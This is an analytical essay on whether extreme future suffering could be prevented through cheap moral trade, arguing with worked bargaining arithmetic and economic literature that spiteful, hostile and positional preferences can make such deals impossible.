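# Positional and hostile preferences as an objection to cheap compromise against extreme suffering

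## The argument that extreme suffering can be bargained away cheaply

The cheap-compromise argument holds that groups with very different values would agree to prevent extreme suffering, because most of them would give up little by doing so. It belongs to a small literature on the long-term future, mostly by philosophers and researchers close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. These writers imagine a time when advanced technology gives people or artificial intelligences control over resources on the scale of planets or galaxies. At that scale, a small sacrifice could spare an enormous number of beings. One objection is that some people have preferences about how others fare. Someone who competes for status or wants an enemy to suffer may lose from a change that takes no money or materials from them.

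The argument concerns s-risks, or suffering risks, which are risks that the future will contain suffering on an astronomical scale. In *A typology of s-risks*, Tobias Baumann (2018) takes this to mean several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today, so even factory farming doesn't count. He sorts s-risks by cause. An incidental s-risk arises when people pursue something else and suffering is a by-product, as in the production of cheap meat. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent; for example, wild animals might be suffering on many planets. An agential s-risk is one that someone causes on purpose. Baumann gives sadism, hatred of another group and the desire for vengeance as possible motives, and adds that war tends to intensify all three.

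80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, has estimated that fewer than 50 people work explicitly on these risks, and guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction are much less likely than extinction itself. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, mentions one reason to expect such outcomes to be improbable: most intelligent agents have incentives to pursue goals other than more suffering. He also observes that moral views that disagree about what is good mostly agree on preventing severe suffering. The cheap-compromise argument builds on that agreement.

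### Moral trade

In what follows, a party is any person, group, state or AI system with its own values and some power to bargain. Relief is any change that prevents or ends extreme suffering.

Parties can trade over moral questions much as they trade goods. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views, and gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty, eats meat because it is convenient, and does not think that animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will give up meat and that Victoria will donate 1 percent of her income to the poor. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering for a modest sum, and several hundred dollars a year go to a cause Paul cares about.

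The friends' deal is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and no party worse off, with each party judging by its own values. Bargaining theorists compare a deal with the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they strike no bargain. For Victoria and Paul, that is the life they were already leading. A party will refuse any deal that leaves it worse off than that. Ord plots the options as dots on a chart, where height shows how good an option is on one party's view and distance to the right shows how good it is on the other's. A voluntary bargain has to lie above and to the right of the disagreement point. If no dot lies there, the parties can sometimes create one with a side payment or a coin toss.

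Trade can work even between people who oppose each other on an issue. In Ord's example, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and her colleague Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. The donations would cancel out. Both think well of Oxfam, so they give it the combined $2,000 instead. The deal requires some area where their views do not conflict. If they held opposite views on everything, including the value of feeding the hungry, there would be no charity they both wanted to fund.

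Ord says that moral trade makes the world better only in the view of those who trade. People outside the deal may think it makes things worse. The chickens that Paul no longer eats had no part in the negotiation, and they benefit because Victoria took part in it. The cheap-compromise argument therefore requires at least one party to the negotiation to represent the sufferers.

### The argument in four premises

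No single author sets out the argument in quite this form, but the versions below share a structure:

1. Some parties care greatly about preventing extreme suffering, and at least one of them speaks for the sufferers and has something to offer in a bargain.
2. The other parties would lose little by granting relief.
3. Parties can make bargains and keep them.
4. Apart from the concern for sufferers in premise 1, nobody's values depend on how others fare.

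If all four hold, the parties who care about preventing extreme suffering can offer the others something they value more than the little they give up, so everyone gains and extreme suffering becomes rare.

Values that meet the fourth condition are separable, meaning they rank outcomes without regard to how well or badly others are doing. A collector who wants paintings and does not mind what anyone else owns has separable values. Compassion is not separable, so premise 4 has to make an exception for it. The condition concerns the parties whose consent the compassionate ones need to obtain by offering something in return.

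Without this separability premise, the second premise is hard to defend. Relieving suffering seems to require little sacrifice when one counts only the resources and other aims that a party gives up directly. Switching to a slightly slower computer program to prevent suffering, for example, sacrifices only a little speed. But a party that wanted the program's victims to suffer would also lose something it valued, and an engineer's estimate of the slowdown would not include that loss. The argument therefore works best for incidental s-risks, where the people responsible are indifferent to the suffering or would gladly avoid it if they had to give up nothing, so modest compensation may be enough to persuade them. It is weaker for agential s-risks, where somebody wants the suffering to happen.

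The third premise also has problems, which Ord treats as the main practical obstacle to moral trade. Victoria has to trust that Paul is keeping off meat, though receipts or occasional checks can help. She also has to trust that he would not have given up meat anyway, which no contract can settle and Paul himself may not know. Worse, a person who cares nothing for animals might start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop, which is close to making a threat.

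### Deep ecologists and animal welfarists

Brian Tomasik (2013) gives a numerical example in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*. Two movements are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, an AI with broadly human abilities or better, and the winner will be able to impose its values on the whole reachable universe. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, with all the suffering they contain. The animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if that means eliminating most wild habitats. Each side values total victory at 100 and defeat at 0. They are evenly matched, so each side's expected value from fighting is 50.

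Tomasik then considers a compromise in which the welfarists ask to remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on. They could keep some of every kind to preserve diversity, and robot animals and painless simulations could add to the spectacle. He supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60 percent as good as winning outright. Each side would then get 60 for certain instead of a gamble with an expected value of 50.

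On a chart of the two sides' scores, the expected results of fighting lie on a straight line from total victory for one side to total victory for the other. Tomasik expects the best available compromises to lie on a concave curve that bulges above this line, which would let both sides do better than the gamble. His illustrative formula is E = 100 − W²/100, where W is the welfarists' score and E the ecologists'. The welfarists' first 10 points lower the ecologists' score by only 1, since the welfarists can begin with the changes the ecologists barely mind. Their last 10 points, from 90 to 100, lower it by 19. If the welfarists get 60, the ecologists can have 64, compared with 40 on the straight line.

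The bulge disappears when the two sets of values are what Tomasik calls "complete polar opposites". The two sides' scores then always add up to 100, so no settlement gives both more than 50. This exception contains his version of the separability premise. If the ecologists were replaced by a party that scored the future by how much the animals suffer, the welfarists would have no compromise to offer. Painless robot predators would be worthless to such a party because it wants the animals to feel pain.

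Real ecologists are not like that, though some are less accommodating than the example requires. Tomasik quotes the environmental philosopher Ned Hettinger, who holds that respecting nature includes respecting painful killing as part of how life sustains itself. In a footnote he adds that the philosopher Daniel Dennett was glad to know there were real predators in his woods and would have been less satisfied with "robot beasties". Neither wishes the prey ill, but if a person values real predation, relieving the prey's suffering removes part of what that person values, and the curve flattens towards the line.

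This kind of clash differs from ordinary competition for materials, which can also leave little to gain from compromise. Tomasik imagines one agent that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. If each values every extra unit as much as the last, and nothing can serve as both, they gain nothing by replacing a gamble on total control with a guaranteed split in proportion to their chances of winning. He then supposes that someone designs a staple with space inside for a paperclip. The two can now bargain, because the staple maker is indifferent to paperclips and can include them at no loss to itself, whereas the design would be useless if it hated them.

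Tomasik also allows for agents with increasing returns, who would rather gamble than share, regardless of what they think of their rivals. If someone believes that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, half the matter M in the universe is worth M²/4 to them, while an even chance at all of it has an expected value of M²/2. He thinks such agents are rare.

### Bargains reflect power

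The even split in the example comes from the even odds. In Tomasik's account, a party with probability p of winning the fight can expect 100p without a deal, so it will accept nothing less. In his second case, the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning and the welfarists 20. He chooses among the acceptable compromises with a standard rule from the mathematician John Nash, which picks the one with the largest product of the two sides' gains over what they would expect from fighting. The welfarists get about 34, roughly a third of what they wanted, and the ecologists get about 88, so both do better than by fighting.

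Tomasik acknowledges that this is unfair. He writes that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power", and animals have none, so their interests count only as much as their advocates' bargaining power allows. He expects the odds to reflect money, political and cultural influence, technology and the prospects for growth. He says he would not settle too early on behalf of wild animals, because he expects concern for them to spread.

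Tomasik applies the same reasoning to a man with hateful views. Farmer Joe believes that African Americans deserve to be slaves and does not want anybody to change his mind. Tomasik replies that opponents of slavery have so much more power than Joe that any compromise with him would be more than 99 percent against slavery. They might even buy his permission to argue with him for a couple of shirts. This is reassuring only because Joe is weak. A party with his opinions and an 80 percent chance of winning could hold out for an outcome worth at least 80 on its own scale.

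### Buying better treatment for digital beings

Some of Tomasik's cases look more like purchases than treaties. Many groups may one day want to run learning programs that contain "suffering subroutines", pieces of software that can feel pain. Negative utilitarians, whose overriding aim is to reduce suffering, could give stars and planets they might otherwise have controlled to these groups in exchange for using painless programs that cost slightly more.

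*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a similar purchase. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether the future could turn out nearly as good as possible if only a minority holds the right moral view and acts on it. Their hope rests mainly on trade. They compare the minority to a multi-millionaire who badly wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait, and can buy most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth because the sellers would rather have the money.

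Their example about suffering concerns digital beings, minds that run on computers. Most people in the future may care little about the welfare of such beings. If better treatment requires few enough resources, the minority who do care can bargain with the majority and improve it considerably. Suppose humane software would take 1 unit of the majority's resources, and the minority would give up as many as 5 to see it used. Both groups are better off if the minority gives the majority more than 1 unit but less than 5 in exchange for using it.

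MacAskill and Moorhouse also explain why the gains could be very large. They call two views resource-compatible when the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could build a society whose members are both blissful and wise, and each group would get far more than it would by using half the resources alone. Groups whose views do not combine in this way may still want different places. People with common-sense ideals could turn the Milky Way into their utopia and leave every other reachable galaxy to total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful than Ord was about the third premise. They suggest that superintelligent AI could make contracts iron-clad and search tirelessly for deals that suit everyone.

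The separability premise enters through the assumption that the majority is indifferent. People who care little about digital beings will agree to treat them better in exchange for little. The example does not cover people who enjoy ruling over digital beings or think those beings deserve punishment. Resource-compatibility has the same limit, because one mind can have both bliss and wisdom, but it is impossible to both torment a particular being and spare it.

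The Forethought essay gives an example of non-separable values when it suggests that some people might want more galactic-scale art installations than their "cosmic rival" has. This is a positional preference, meaning a preference about one's standing compared with others. The example appears in a discussion of whether very rich people would spend their wealth on altruism, and the later pages on trade do not return to it. In those pages, the essay warns that large mutual gains are unlikely between groups whose desire for more resources never diminishes. It adds that two groups who agree that worship matters most but disagree about the deity may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist. It also warns that threats could destroy much of the value that trade creates, and that the result of any bargain depends on who has power and on what happens without an agreement.

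### Shared interests without a price

Lukas Gloor reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*. He imagines a future that is splendid for most people but in which some suffer because of a particular problem. He writes that virtually all value systems favor solving that problem in a targeted way, and that very few favor a solution that would also do away with the happy lives around it. His point about method is sound, because a targeted solution requires little direct sacrifice. But "virtually all" is a claim about what people value, and the essay names exceptions. Those in power might follow an ideology of hatred toward certain out-groups, or a distorted libertarianism might grant every person, "including a few sadists", an astronomical share of resources to use as they please.

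A weaker, more defensible claim is that people with different priorities already want some of the same things. In *Common ground for longtermists*, Baumann (2020) discusses two groups within effective altruism: those who mainly want humanity to survive and flourish, and those who mainly want to prevent the worst outcomes. He argues that both should welcome better values, fewer large-scale conflicts, more careful thought about powerful technologies and a political system that works. Neither group has to compensate the other for these. His example of a win-win is cultured meat, which would spare animals without requiring people to change what they eat.

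Baumann's claim requires much less than the cheap-compromise argument. The two camps need not settle their remaining disputes, and neither has to compensate the other. His claim also concerns an unusual group of people who, by his description, try to be impartially altruistic and hold that the wellbeing of all sentient beings matters. Such people have no wish to see anyone suffer, so the separability premise is not a problem among them. Baumann himself notes how uncommon these views are in wider society. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* extends the claim to "people with diverse views", who on its account have significant common ground in keeping a safe distance from the very worst futures. That is probably true of most people. But a bargain over agential s-risks would have to include whoever holds power at the time, and Baumann's list of shared worries includes totalitarian rule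 and leaders with malevolent personalities. He discusses such rulers as a danger that both camps should work to prevent, and does not suggest that either camp could strike a deal with them.

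## Testing whether a bargain can benefit every party

Two simple arithmetic tests show when a bargain over relief can leave every party better off than at the disagreement point. The first applies when a party minds that the victims stop suffering. The second applies when the parties to the bargain mind each other's gains, which can prevent a deal even if nobody wishes the victims ill.

### Paying an opponent for relief

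Suppose that supporters of relief want to buy s units of it from an opponent that controls whether the suffering continues. One unit might be a year without torment for one being. The opponent's direct cost, c per unit, is what it gives up in resources or other aims, leaving aside its feelings about the sufferers. Its hostility cost, h per unit, is what it loses by its own values because someone it wants to suffer no longer does. The supporters would pay up to w per unit. All three amounts are in one currency, so h is the amount of resources that would exactly compensate the opponent for the second loss, and it is infinite if no amount would be enough.

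At the disagreement point the suffering continues and nobody pays. The opponent will accept a total payment t only if it covers both losses, and the supporters will pay no more than relief is worth to them. A payment therefore works if

(c + h)s ≤ t ≤ ws.

The payments that satisfy this condition, and so leave neither side worse off, make up the bargaining range. Take 100 units of relief, with a direct cost of 0.1 per unit and supporters who would pay 2 per unit:

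| Hostility cost per unit (h) | Least the opponent would accept | Most the supporters would pay | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 200 | 10 to 200 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 200 | 60 to 200 |
| 3 | 310 | 200 | empty |

The cheap-compromise argument shows only that c is small, and c is equally small in all three rows. If a new technology made relief free, the opponent in the last row would still demand 300. In this example, no payment can benefit both parties once h exceeds 1.9, which is w minus c. MacAskill and Moorhouse's deal over humane software, which would cost the majority 1 unit and be worth 5 to the minority, would also fail if the majority's hostility cost exceeded 4.

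The number of victims does not affect whether a range exists, because s multiplies both sides of the condition. With ten times as many beings, the hostile opponent in the last row would demand 3,100 and the supporters would offer 2,000. Scale matters only if the cost per unit changes with the quantity. Suppose the opponent's hostility cost rises with each victim it loses, from 0.03 for the first to 0.06 for the second and so on up to 3 for the hundredth. The supporters could then buy relief for 63 of the hundred. The opponent's total cost is 1.99 for the sixty-third victim, just under the supporters' limit of 2, and 2.02 for the sixty-fourth. Tomasik's deep ecologists had costs that rose in this way, which is why his two movements could reach a partial compromise.

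Hostility costs also add up across people, because one victim's pain can gratify any number of onlookers. The resources needed to end that pain don't increase with the number of onlookers. If a thousand parties each have a veto and would each lose just 0.002 per unit, their hostility costs come to 2 per unit. With resources included, the total is 2.1, which is more than the supporters' offer of 2. The supporters' valuations also add up if they pool their money.

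Now suppose the supporters are in control, and the victims will go free unless the supporters agree to let them suffer. The opponent with an h of 3 would pay up to 310 for that agreement, and supporters who value relief at 200 would gain by accepting 250. A rich sadist could therefore buy suffering under the same numbers that rule out buying relief. Supporters who think nobody should sell such a thing would refuse, but then w is only what they would pay for relief, not a price at which they would give it up.

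### When the parties mind each other's gains

The opponent may have no feelings about the victims but still dislike the people who want to help them. If a deal gives parties A and B gains of a and b in resources or other aims, compared with the disagreement point, A might value the deal at a − αb and B might value it at b − βa, where α and β are positive. If α is 0.5, A would give up half a unit to deprive B of one. The formula fits parties who care about the size of each other's gains, but not those who care only about rank.

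A benefits if a is greater than αb, and B benefits if b is greater than βa. In a deal that enriches both, a and b are positive, so dividing by a turns these conditions into limits on the ratio of B's gain to A's:

β < b/a < 1/α.

Some ratio satisfies both limits only if β is less than 1/α, which is the same as saying that αβ is less than 1.

If α = 0.5 and β = 0.8, their product is 0.4, and B's gain must be more than 0.8 times A's and less than twice A's for both to accept. If each gains 10, A values the deal at 10 − 5 = 5 and B at 10 − 8 = 2, so both accept. If A gains 10 and B gains 5, B values the deal at 5 − 8 = −3 and refuses, even though the deal would make it richer. B has a relative-gain concern, which is a reason to refuse a beneficial deal because a rival would gain more from it.

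When αβ is above 1, no deal that enriches both parties can satisfy both, but some deals that make both poorer can. If A loses x and B loses y, A is content when αy is greater than x, and B is content when βx is greater than y. The ratio y/x must therefore lie between 1/α and β, which is possible only if αβ is greater than 1. With α = 2 and β = 0.8, for example, A could lose 10 and B could lose 6. A would value the result at −10 + 12 = 2, and B would value it at −6 + 8 = 2. Both would prefer these guaranteed losses to leaving things as they are, even though B gives A's losses less weight than its own. When αβ is exactly 1, neither shared gains nor shared losses can satisfy both.

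Because the test uses the product of α and β, both parties can gain even if one is very malicious, provided the other's malice is low enough. If α is 5, both can gain as long as β is below 0.2, but B's gain would have to be less than a fifth of A's.

Rivalry between buyer and seller narrows the range of payments found in the first test. In the case with no hostility towards the victims, any payment t from 10 to 200 would do. The opponent, A, gains t − 10 and the supporters, B, gain 200 − t, for a total surplus of 190. Suppose now that the opponent minds the supporters' gains at a rate of 0.5, and the supporters mind the opponent's at 0.8. A payment of 20 no longer works, because the opponent would gain 10 and the supporters 180, which the opponent would value at 10 − 90 = −80. Only payments between about 73 and 116 leave both better off. As the product of the two rates, αβ, approaches 1,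 the range shrinks to a single point. A larger surplus would not widen it then, because the condition depends on the ratio of the gains, not their size.

Both tests assume that everyone knows everyone else's values. Auction designers cannot assume this, so they look for rules that give bidders no reason to lie. In *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025) consider bidders who put their own reward first but, between outcomes that reward them equally, prefer the one that gives their opponents less. They look for rules under which nobody loses by taking part, honesty is each bidder's best strategy and spite has no effect. If the rules must also treat all bidders alike, or be efficient, the only ones that qualify never award the item to anybody. The result concerns the sale of a single item, and real negotiators can accept rules that are not fully immune to spite.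 But it suggests that spite can cause problems well below the threshold of αβ = 1, because these bidders would not sacrifice anything of their own to hurt a rival.

### More than two parties

Suppose that n parties are negotiating and that each values a deal at its own gain minus α times the sum of the others' gains. If each gains g, each values the deal at g − (n − 1)αg, which is positive only if α is below 1/(n − 1). Above that limit, everyone would welcome an equal loss for all. The limit also applies to unequal divisions, because the parties' valuations add up to the total gain multiplied by 1 − (n − 1)α. If that factor is zero or negative, a deal that increases total wealth must leave at least one party no better off by its own values. The limit is 1 for two parties, 0.5 for three and 0.01 for 101, so in a large group even slight resentment of each other member's gain is enough to prevent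 any increase in total wealth that everyone would welcome.

A bargain can benefit every party much more easily if each party subtracts α times the average gain of the others from its own. An equal gain of g is then worth g − αg to each of them, so α need only be below 1, however many parties there are. The first formula fits a party that resents every rival separately, so that a hundred prosperous rivals are a hundred times as bad as one, while the second fits a party that compares itself with a typical member of the group. With 101 parties, the threshold for α is a hundred times higher under the second formula, so anyone who claims that spite would or would not prevent a global bargain has to choose between them.

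Weights can also apply to the others' overall satisfaction, which includes their feelings about everyone else. Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, analyse the resulting loop. If A and B dislike each other, a gain for A upsets B, B's distress pleases A, and A's added pleasure upsets B again. Each round multiplies the effect by αβ, so it dies away if αβ is below 1 and grows without limit if αβ is above 1. Their two-person example has the same threshold, and they comment that mutual spite "cannot be too strong". Below the threshold, A's overall satisfaction is (a − αb)/(1 − αβ), which is a positive multiple of the earlier formula, so the same deals pass.

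With more parties, this version is less restrictive. Heifetz and colleagues assume that no change in satisfaction can reinforce itself for everyone at once. For n identical parties who dislike one another, this condition requires only that α be below 1, whatever the size of the group, because a gain for B annoys C as well as A, and C's annoyance partly consoles A. Such malice is odd, but the comparison shows how much the condition depends on what exactly a party resents.

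### Why peaceful trade is weak evidence

Hostile groups often trade with each other, but their hostility could still be strong enough to prevent a bargain over relief. *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues, 2011) studies competitive markets in which people care about others' fortunes as well as their own, and finds a large class of such preferences that do not affect market behaviour.

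Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2009) set out the conditions in the working paper of the same title. How each person ranks bundles of goods for their own use must not depend on what other people consume or could afford to consume. Utility can then be written as V(m, everything else), where m measures how good a person's own consumption is for that person and V rises with m. Preferences must be continuous, and people must always want more for themselves and prefer a mixture of two equally good bundles to either one. Buyers and sellers take prices as given, and firms maximise profit. Under these conditions, the market reaches the same equilibria as it would if everyone were selfish and kept the same tastes.

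For example, a man who hates his neighbour still buys bread at the going price, since going hungry would do the neighbour no harm. Dufwenberg and colleagues also prove the converse. If demand is smooth and a person's purchases never respond to other people's circumstances, that person's preferences must have this form.

Their most extreme example is a "Hateful Society" of two identical people, each of whom values an outcome at his or her own utility minus twice the other's. In the notation of the second test, α and β are both 2, so their product is 4. Between them, the two people own one unit of each of two goods. Destroying everything is Pareto efficient, because any other allocation that was better for one would be worse for the other. If they cannot destroy the goods, every efficient allocation leaves at least one of them with none of one good. Yet these preferences meet the conditions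 for ordinary market behaviour, so in a market where they take prices as given, the two will trade like any selfish pair, even though by their full values both would prefer that the goods were destroyed.

Dufwenberg and colleagues call preferences of this kind separable, but in a weaker sense than the cheap-compromise argument needs. Weakly separable preferences include others' fates in a way that never changes what a party would choose for itself, whereas the separable values in the argument's fourth premise leave others' fates out altogether. For example, an art collector might also want his enemies to live in agony. If their agony has no influence on which paintings he prefers, his preferences are weakly separable, and a dealer would notice nothing unusual about him. He would still demand a lot in return for letting his enemies go, so a negotiator can't learn anything about h from his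 normal behavior in the art market.

The result has limits even for markets. Dufwenberg and colleagues point out that small shareholders who envy a large one might vote against maximising profit, because the lost profit would matter to the large shareholder but hardly to them. Heidhues and Riedel (2011), in *Do social preferences matter in competitive markets?*, find that people with social preferences typically stop behaving as if they were selfish when outcomes are uncertain. They also find that social preferences affect both demand and market outcomes when there are public goods, which everyone shares whether or not they pay. Relief resembles a public good, since the same change in the victims' condition reaches everyone who cares about it, whether they want that condition to improve or worsen. A bargain about the distant future also involves great uncertainty. Such a bargain is therefore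 closer to the cases in which hostility would show than to everyday trade.

### What economists' welfare theorems require

A more formal defence of cheap compromise might appeal to the second welfare theorem. According to this theorem, under certain conditions, a market can reach any Pareto-efficient allocation after a suitable redistribution of wealth. Dufwenberg and colleagues extend the theorem to people who care about others' well-being, but they need a further condition that they call social monotonicity. Starting from any allocation, it must be possible to divide any additional resources so that everyone is better off, judged by all of their own values, including their feelings about the others.

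For two people with the linear preferences of the second test, this condition holds exactly when αβ is below 1. The hateful society fails it, since no division of extra goods would please both members. Other forms of envy satisfy it easily. Dufwenberg and colleagues adapt a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike being behind others and, to a lesser degree, being ahead of them. An equal rise in everyone's well-being leaves the gaps unchanged, so everyone gains, however much they hate being behind.

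Even where the theorem holds, it does not establish everything the cheap-compromise argument needs, because it does not imply that every party would consent to the initial redistribution or that an efficient outcome contains no extreme suffering. If one party enjoys another's pain enough, relieving that pain may not be a Pareto improvement.

Goodwill doesn't guarantee that a market will produce the available gains either. In another example from Dufwenberg and colleagues, two people have one unit each of a single good and a third has nothing. Each of the first two values a unit in the other's hands at 1 and a unit in the third person's hands at two-thirds. Neither will give anything to the third person, so each ends up with a value of 1. If both gave their unit to the third person, each would get a value of four-thirds, and the third person would have two units. They need a binding agreement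 to reach that outcome. Supporters of relief could fail to raise the money that w represents for the same reason.

Later work has found other conditions under which markets are efficient when people affect one another. In *When Do Markets Work?*, Li, Zenou and Zhou (2026) show that markets can be efficient if, roughly speaking, people's positions in the networks of who affects whom are in the same proportion for every good, as they are when all goods share a single network. Where markets fail, they show that personalised prices for the effects people have on each other can restore efficiency. These prices may leave some people worse off than before, especially those who used to receive large benefits for free. Anyone made worse off would have reason to veto the change if it required their consent, so an efficient scheme can still fail the test for a voluntary bargain.

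### Goodwill, malice and envy

Economists first used this kind of reasoning to explain why the rich might agree to help the poor. Hochman and Rodgers (1969), in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, imagine that Mutt earns $10,000 a year and Jeff earns $3,000, and that Mutt is happier when Jeff's income rises. Mutt may then gain from giving Jeff money. He will want to continue until giving Jeff another dollar is worth no more to him than keeping it.

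Each man may like, dislike or be indifferent to the other's income, which makes nine combinations. Hochman and Rodgers consider only transfers that go from Mutt, the richer man, to Jeff, harm neither and do not reverse their positions, so Mutt can give at most $3,500. Such a transfer is possible only in the three combinations where Mutt likes Jeff's income to rise. If Mutt is indifferent or hostile, giving away money makes him worse off. Jeff's feelings matter much less. If he resents Mutt's wealth, he gains from a transfer both because his own income rises and because Mutt's falls.

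Goodwill is necessary in their model but not sufficient. Mutt must value a dollar for Jeff more than a dollar of his own, which is a demanding standard for a cash gift. Relief from extreme suffering can meet it far more easily, because a small sacrifice may do the sufferer a great deal of good. In the first test, goodwill towards the victims appears as a negative h. If a party gives up 0.1 for each unit of relief it grants and values that unit at 0.15 out of sympathy, it gains 0.05 per unit without any payment.

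Hochman and Rodgers see a role for government because, in a large group, each rich person may leave the giving to others. A tax can then make the transfers that the givers themselves want. They concede in a footnote that a uniform tax would not fit everyone's preferences, since some rich people don't care about the incomes of the poor or dislike seeing them rise.

In *Pareto desirable redistribution* (1973), the economist Geoffrey Brennan used "malice" for a distaste for other people's income and "envy" for a distaste that grows with each extra dollar the other person gets, so that a dollar going to a rich person is resented more than a dollar going to a poor one. If well-being takes the place of income, an envious party in this sense minds improvements least when they go to the people who are worst off, so it may object only slightly to relieving extreme suffering. Malice need not be weaker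 towards the worst off. It may even be strongest towards people in agony, if their agony is what the malicious party wants.

Malice and envy can also lead rich people to give to the poor. Suppose that each of eleven rich people dislikes another rich person having an extra dollar as much as losing 20 cents, and dislikes a poor person having an extra dollar as much as losing 5 cents. If each gives a dollar to the same poor person, each giver loses $1, gains the equivalent of $2 from the other ten givers' losses, and loses the equivalent of 55 cents because the poor person is $11 richer. Every giver comes out 45 cents ahead. But they would do better by burning the money, which would leave each of them $1 ahead. People with such preferences may therefore help the poor as a by-product of hurting one another, but only if they cannot destroy the money instead.

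Laboratory evidence confirms that people sometimes oppose changes that would benefit others without harming anyone. *Envy, malice and Pareto efficiency* (Beckman, Formby and Smith, 2002) reports experiments in several countries in which opposition to Pareto gains reached 60 percent in some cases. The rate varied strongly with the country and with a person's position relative to others. It is a better measure of how common such feelings are than of how strong they are, because when a change brings a person nothing, a − αb is negative for any positive α, and even faint resentment is a reason to oppose it. A small payment might overcome resentment that faint. Opposition fell to 10 percent overall behind a veil of ignorance, when participants did not know which position would be theirs. Parties might therefore agree on relief more easily before they know who will gain from it.

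## When relief threatens someone's status

The tests for mutual gain deal with people who mind the size of someone else's gain. Many people care instead about their standing relative to others. Helping the worst off could lower these people's standing even if it takes nothing from them.

Economists call a good positional when its value depends largely on how it compares with what other people have. Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). However rich a society becomes, only a few people can hold its top jobs, and a house in the country stops being quiet once everyone can afford one nearby. Hirsch compared the competition for such goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

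Economic growth cannot raise everyone's rank, because one person can move up only if another moves down. It cannot give everyone a bigger lead either, because one person's lead over another is the other's deficit. If all incomes double, the rich person's lead doubles and so does the poor person's deficit.

In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, the economist Robert Frank argues that competition for position can do others large, tangible harm that they have few ways to avoid, as well as hurting their feelings. For example, when parents bid up the price of houses near good schools, other parents must pay more or settle for a worse school. Frank proposes a remedy similar to the charges that governments impose on polluters.

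People therefore have practical reasons to care about rank, but these are seldom reasons to oppose relief, because a being in agony is not competing with them for a house or a job. It might compete later, as freed slaves competed for paid work, so someone who expects this could object to relief for that reason.

### Rank, lead and having someone below

Positional preferences take several forms. Some people want a high rank, however wide the gaps are, some want to be far ahead, and others want only to avoid last place. In *Last-Place Aversion*, Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues (2013) model this last preference as a bonus that everyone receives except the person at the bottom.

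Suppose Anna, Boris, Clara and David have welfare levels of 100, 60, 40 and −1000, where a negative number means a life dominated by suffering. An improvement in David's life threatens Clara's status the most, because she is next to last. The table shows how her position changes as his welfare rises. It assumes that changes in her lead don't matter to her while it exceeds 50 points.

| David's welfare | Clara's rank | Clara's lead over David | Part of the lead that matters to her | Is anyone below her? |
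|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | third | 1,040 | 50 | yes |
| −10 | third | 50 | 50 | yes |
| 10 | third | 30 | 30 | yes |
| 39 | third | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 50 | last | none | none | no |

Raising David to 10 changes nobody's rank. If Clara cares only about rank, or about having someone below her, she loses nothing. If she cares about the size of her lead, she still loses nothing from the first 990 points of David's improvement, from −1000 to −10. The next 20 points reduce the part of her lead that matters from 50 to 30. Anna and Boris lose nothing, since both are still at least 50 points ahead of David. So about 98 percent of the improvement takes nothing from anyone, and only Clara has any reason to ask for compensation for the rest.

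Most people with status concerns of this kind would accept relief from extreme suffering but resist equality. Clara starts to object when David's life is nearly tolerable, and she objects more as he catches up with her. If he reaches 50, she will rank last.

The result depends on the assumption that very large leads stop mattering. Suppose instead that every point of lead is worth a tenth of a point of welfare, with no limit. Clara would then lose the equivalent of 101 points if David were raised to 10, and so would Anna and Boris. The three would demand 303 points of compensation in total, and they would have demanded less if David had been suffering less to begin with. With such preferences, relieving the most extreme suffering would require the most compensation.

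Clara seems unlikely to feel much grander with David at −1000 than at −900, but economists have not measured how people value leads of that size. Kuziemko and colleagues reviewed earlier research on ordinary differences in income and found no consensus on whether the effect of relative income is nonlinear.

People also tend to compare themselves with those around them. The same review cites a Danish study in which income rank within a small neighbourhood predicted financial satisfaction better than income itself did. If Clara compares herself only with her neighbours, relief for a distant animal or a digital mind won't affect her status, however much its welfare improves. The people most likely to object are near the bottom themselves and regard the sufferers as part of their own group. If Clara were at −950, even modest relief for David alone would raise him above her. But someone in that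 position rarely has much bargaining power and would usually qualify for relief too.

### Experiments on rank and relative income

Kuziemko and colleagues tested last-place aversion with two kinds of game. In one, they divided 84 people into groups of six, randomly gave each member a different sum from $1.75 to $3.00, and showed everyone the ranking. Each player then chose between a guaranteed 13 cents and a gamble with a 75 percent chance of winning 50 cents and a 25 percent chance of losing a dollar. The two options were worth about the same on average, but winning the gamble could raise a player's rank. Players chose the gamble 59 percent of the time, and those in last place chose it about 13 percentage points more often than the rest.

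The other game is closer to a decision about relief. Players held sums a dollar apart, from $1 to $6, and most of them had to give an extra $2, which was not their own money, to the person just above or just below them. If they gave it to the person below, that person overtook them. Among 42 players, three-quarters of the choices favoured the poorer person. The rate was above 80 percent in the top half of the ranking and below 60 percent for players in second-to-last place. A version with 72 players in groups of eight produced a similar but smaller dip near the bottom.

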